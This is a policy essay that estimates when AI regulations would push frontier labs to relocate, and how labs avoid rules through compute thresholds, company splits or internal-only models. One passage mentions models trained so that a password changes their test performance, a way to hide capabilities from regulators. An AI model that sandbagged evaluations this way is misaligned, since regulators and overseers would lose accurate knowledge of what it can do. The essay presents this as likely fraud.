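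Suppose a lab would spend $2 million each to move 2,000 people, and another $16 billion to open new training sites late while still paying for the old ones. The move would cost $20 billion, or $4 billion a year over five years. Suppose the lab would also lose $6 billion a year because lenders charged more, some researchers quit and federal agencies stopped buying from it. Leaving would then make financial sense only if it saved the lab more than $10 billion a year.

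### Four rules

Suppose a law requiring published safety plans costs a lab $100 million a year, mostly for staff. If the law covers any lab that sells in the country, leaving would spare the lab only some paperwork on models it never sells. If that paperwork makes up 5% of the cost, leaving would save $5 million a year.

A rule that requires testing and lets the government block a release costs much more. Suppose the lab releases two models a year, the government tests each for eight weeks, and each week of waiting costs $100 million in profit. The delays then cost $1.6 billion a year. A one-in-ten chance each year that the government blocks a model for six months adds about $260 million, and the lab's own work on the tests could bring C to $2 billion. If this rule also covers sales, s is again about 0.05.

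Under strict liability for catastrophic harm, a lab would pay for a disaster its model caused even if it had been careful. A one-in-a-thousand chance each year of a $1 trillion disaster costs $1 billion a year on average. Insurers would charge more than that because, as Lorica points out, they have little history to use in pricing such risks, so let C be $3 billion. A lab that moved could still face American lawsuits over harm in the United States. It would escape some claims over harm elsewhere, and Americans might struggle to collect from it, so s might be 0.2.

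The fourth rule halts the training of more capable models in one country. If rivals abroad kept training them and took half the lab's revenue, the lab would lose $25 billion a year in profit. It would also spend less on training but lose the growth its investors paid for, and these two effects might roughly cancel out. Training abroad would avoid nearly all of the loss, so s is about 0.9.

| Rule | C, per year | s | Saved by leaving, per year | More than $10 billion? |
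|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety plans | $0.1 billion | 0.05 | $0.005 billion | No |
| Testing, with power to block | $2 billion | 0.05 | $0.1 billion | No |
| Strict liability | $3 billion | 0.2 | $0.6 billion | No |
| Halt on training in one country | $25 billion | 0.9 | $22.5 billion | Yes |

The halt costs about twelve times as much as testing because it removes the model, while testing only delays the income from it. But a high cost isn't enough to make a lab leave. A ban on selling new models to Americans would also cost the lab billions, but it would still apply if the lab moved. A high s isn't enough either. If the testing rule covered whatever a lab did in the country and s were 0.9, leaving would save only $1.8 billion a year.

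A ceiling that only slowed training would fall in between. With s at 0.9, the lab would gain by leaving only if the ceiling cost it more than about $11 billion a year.

### A short halt or a long one

Whether the halt would make the lab leave depends heavily on how long the lab expects it to last. Spread over five years, the $20 billion cost of moving is $4 billion a year. If the halt lasted one year, the lab would have to recover the full $20 billion in that year and would also lose $6 billion in profit. Moving would cost $26 billion and save $22.5 billion, so the lab would stay. If the halt lasted two years, the total yearly cost would fall to $16 billion and the lab would leave. With these numbers, the break-even point is between 14 and 15 months.

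A real lab would probably wait longer, because a large new data centre takes about two years to build and the lab could avoid little of the halt before it was finished. A short pause with a credible end date is therefore much less likely to drive labs away than an open-ended one. But governments often extend temporary measures, and a lab that expected this might start building abroad on the first day of the pause.

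The lab could also keep its headquarters, staff and customers in place and train only its next model abroad. If that reduced M and L to a combined $3 billion a year, the lab would have reason to move training to escape any location-based training rule that cost it more than about $3.3 billion a year. That is less than a third of the cost that would make the whole lab leave, so training is likely to move first, provided the government allows the chips to be exported.

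### Staying under a compute threshold

Leaving a jurisdiction is expensive, and a lab may find a cheaper way to avoid a rule without moving. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) classifies ways for companies to avoid the EU AI Act. It includes only tactics that obey the letter of the law, defeat its purpose and save the company money.

One way to avoid a rule is to put a product outside the law's scope. When the EU began regulating genetically modified crops, seed companies altered seeds with radiation and chemicals instead. An AI company could run its system outside the EU and have a person there use the output to make decisions about Europeans. A second way is to use an exemption, as Japan did when it killed about 330 whales a year under an exemption for scientific research. A third is to put a model in a category with lighter duties, for example by keeping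 its training compute below 10^25 operations.

Yew and her coauthors mostly predict these tactics from older cases, because the Act is too new for much evidence of avoidance. The incentive is also hard to measure. They cite estimates that compliance could cost as much as €400,000, or add up to 17 per cent to development costs. For a frontier lab, €400,000 is negligible, but 17 per cent of the cost of a $1 billion model is $170 million, which would pay for a lot of legal work on avoiding the rules.

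Staying under a compute threshold is attractive only to a lab that is already close to it. A lab planning to use 1.2 × 10^26 operations could get below the American states' threshold of 10^26 by cutting a quarter of its training compute. A lab planning to use 10^27 would have to cut more than 90 per cent, and would probably fall behind its rivals. Similarly, most of the public companies that kept their floats just below the Sarbanes-Oxley thresholds were already close to them.

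However, a lab can make a model more capable without using more training compute. Yew and colleagues cite distilled models and small models that perform as well as larger ones. They also suggest that a lab could spread training over many separate devices, which would make the total compute hard to measure and give the lab an excuse for not knowing it had crossed the threshold.

Models can also fall below a threshold without anyone trying to avoid it. In September 2024, the month Newsom vetoed SB 1047, OpenAI released o1, which reasons at length before it answers, and a smaller version called o1-mini. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, think SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered o1-mini, although it beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding. Such models perform better when they use more computing power to answer each question,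 which a threshold on training compute doesn't count.

Even total training compute is hard to define. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether it should include the compute used to generate artificial training data or to repeat a failed run. If two states answered differently, the law could cover the same model in only one of them.

The EU has a partial remedy. Caputo (2025) explains in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that the EU's threshold only creates a presumption, and that the European Commission can also bring in a smaller model based on its abilities. But he expects the threshold to matter more in practice, because the EU's AI Office can't examine every model. A lab could also make its model look weaker by choosing which tests to report. Researchers have already trained models so that a password changes how well they do on a test. Hiding a model's abilities from a regulator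 this way would probably be fraud.

### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball, a policy analyst who later joined the White House, and Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, would base a law's coverage on characteristics of the company. Their sample wording would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the past year, or planned to spend that much in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration.

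A law that applied to leading AI companies rather than to individual models would cover o1-mini because OpenAI made it, whatever its training compute. It would also cover dangers that do not come from any one model, such as a spy stealing an unpublished training method or an employee sabotaging a lab's safety systems. Legislators would need to update it less often, since the list of leading companies changes more slowly than their models.

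The obvious way around such a law is to split the company. A lab that spends $1.8 billion on research could divide the work between two firms that spend $900 million each. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators have dealt with this tactic before. Banking regulators, for example, can treat companies under common control as one, and labour law has a similar test. With so few frontier labs, a sudden split would also be easy to notice. Their argument is convincing for subsidiaries, but less so for a lab that pays an independent startup to train a model and then licenses it.

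The larger drawback is that a spending trigger misses small companies. If a firm that spent $50 million could build a model that helped people make biological weapons, the law would not apply to the firm. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit this and have no good answer for a world in which such abilities spread widely, although they think the leading companies would still need rules of their own.

A company trigger, which would halt an American company's training wherever it took place, would remove the gain from training in Finland. The lab would have to stop being American, which returns the threshold for leaving to $10 billion a year. In the example, leaving would still be worthwhile because it would save $22.5 billion. But if the government also banned Americans from buying models that broke the halt, the lab would recover only its foreign customers, a third of its sales. Leaving would then save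 about $8 billion, so the lab would stay. Under such a ban, Americans would have to do without the best foreign models, and their government would have to find a way to keep those models out.

Anthropic (2026) combined both kinds of trigger in its June *Advanced AI Framework*. Its proposed duties would apply to developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and also either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Requiring both conditions exempts a university with one large model, but it also weakens the rule by exempting a lab that spends $5 billion a year and keeps every model under the compute threshold. Anthropic suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may eventually make sense. Anthropic would be covered under any of these versions, so the choice mostly affects its smaller competitors.

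### Keeping models in-house

A lab can also avoid a rule about sales by not selling. Yew and her coauthors add that the AI Act's exemption for research doesn't clearly exclude commercial research. A lab could label a project research, avoid the duties and later use the results in its products. This might happen even without planning if the same team does both research and product work and nobody carefully tracks which results end up in products.

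Lorica describes two proposals that would close the gap. One would make labs evaluate an internal model before using it to build its successor. The other would require three to nine months of public deployment before a lab could use a model for its own research, which would remove any advantage from holding the model back. But Lorica doubts that public use would reveal the risks of giving a model access to a lab's research tools, and the requirement would also expose the public to the model first.

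Rules on internal use restore the incentive to leave, because they apply to what a lab does in its own offices. Suppose the public-deployment rule delayed the example lab's research enough to cost it $12 billion a year. If the rule applied only within the country and s were 0.9, leaving would save the lab $10.8 billion a year, just enough to make the move worthwhile. Moving only the research team and its chips would be worthwhile even if the rule cost the lab much less.

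Disclosure rules cost labs much less. Anthropic proposes that labs publish a risk report at least every six months, covering any internal models substantially riskier than the ones they sell. Even if a lab could avoid the whole cost by leaving, the saving would be too small to justify a move. A government could therefore learn a good deal about internal models without driving labs away, though disclosure alone would not let it stop the use of a dangerous one.

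### What recent testing proposals would do

Several proposals from 2026 would make testing mandatory. OpenAI published a blueprint in June, and *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines it line by line for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. In July, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, proposed the Secure AI Development Act, which would create "a mandatory secure testing environment" for the most advanced models (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026). The law firm King & Spalding notes that the bill would not require labs to get approval or fix problems the testers found.

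The Senate draft from September goes further. Stan reports that a company could challenge a blocked release in federal court, but that the negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have or who would run the tests.

| Proposal | Who tests | When | Could the government block a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint | The federal testing centre, CAISI | Before public release, once CAISI has the capacity | No |
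| Secure AI Development Act | The National Security Agency | It gets access at least 21 days before a model enters "interstate or foreign commerce" | No |
| Anthropic's framework | Independent evaluators | Regularly, starting within six months of the law | Several options, including bans on further releases |
| Senate draft | Not settled | Not published | Yes |

### Making a testing rule harder to flee

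Applying the rule to sales is the most effective way to reduce flight, because it brings s close to zero. However, Warner's bill covers "foreign commerce", so it might apply to an American lab that sold a model only to Germans, but not to the same lab if it moved to Canada and sold the model to Germans from there. In the example, this gap would raise s to about a third and the saving to about $700 million a year, still far too little to justify leaving. The drawback of applying the rule to sales is that the government may see a dangerous model only when it is nearly ready to sell, and never see one that the lab keeps to itself.

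Exemptions for small firms help because these firms can move most easily and are least able to afford fixed costs. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill from July, would set duties by developer size. Each exemption leaves some models untested and gives firms another threshold to stay under. Khan adds that audits and evaluations can still impose a sudden cost on a startup when it reaches the frontier. Phasing in the duties as a company grows would make that increase smaller, but it would also make the law longer and harder to follow.

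Governments can also phase in duties. Under OpenAI's blueprint, testing would become mandatory only after CAISI had enough experts and equipment. This would keep a short-staffed regulator from delaying every model in the first years. But models would go untested in the meantime, and the blueprint would also have Congress override state laws on the same risks. Khan warns that if Congress did this too early, the state rules would disappear before the federal ones worked. Advance notice also gives labs time to build abroad, so phasing suits a testing rule much better than a ceiling on training.

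OpenAI also proposes a deadline for each test, with the lab free to release its model if CAISI misses it. That would limit the lab's losses, but Khan objects that the rule would be weakest when the regulator was busiest. She suggests a limited extension instead. Spending more on testers could make the rule cheaper for labs without weakening it. Khan estimates that a House draft implies about $100 million a year for CAISI, while in the example, cutting each test from eight weeks to four would save one lab $800 million a year.

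Limits on the power to block could reduce the risk of arbitrary decisions, which labs seem to dislike more than strict ones. Anthropic's options include making the agency go to court before imposing a penalty, and letting it act only on listed violations, such as a missing evaluation or an evaluator's finding of significant catastrophic risk. The second option would stop a government from punishing a lab for its politics, but it could also leave the agency unable to act if its own experts found a danger the evaluator had missed.

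If countries recognised each other's tests, labs wouldn't have to repeat them. If three countries each tested a model for eight weeks, one after another, the lab would wait 24 weeks instead of eight. The saving would often be smaller, because tests can run at the same time. Anthropic already submits models to both the American and the British government testers before release. Recognition would help small countries most, since a lab might skip a small market that insisted on its own test. But labs might take their models to the most lenient tester. Anthropic has the same worry about private evaluators, and suggests that governments rate them and assign highly rated ones to labs at random.

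None of these choices does much to stop a lab from escaping a long halt on training by training elsewhere, but joint adoption can. If every country with enough chips and electricity had the same ceiling, s would be close to zero and a lab would have nowhere useful to go. If one of them stayed out, s could remain close to 0.9, so that country could demand large concessions for joining. The others might have to raise the ceiling until it agreed, and the countries would then need inspectors in each other's data centres to check compliance.
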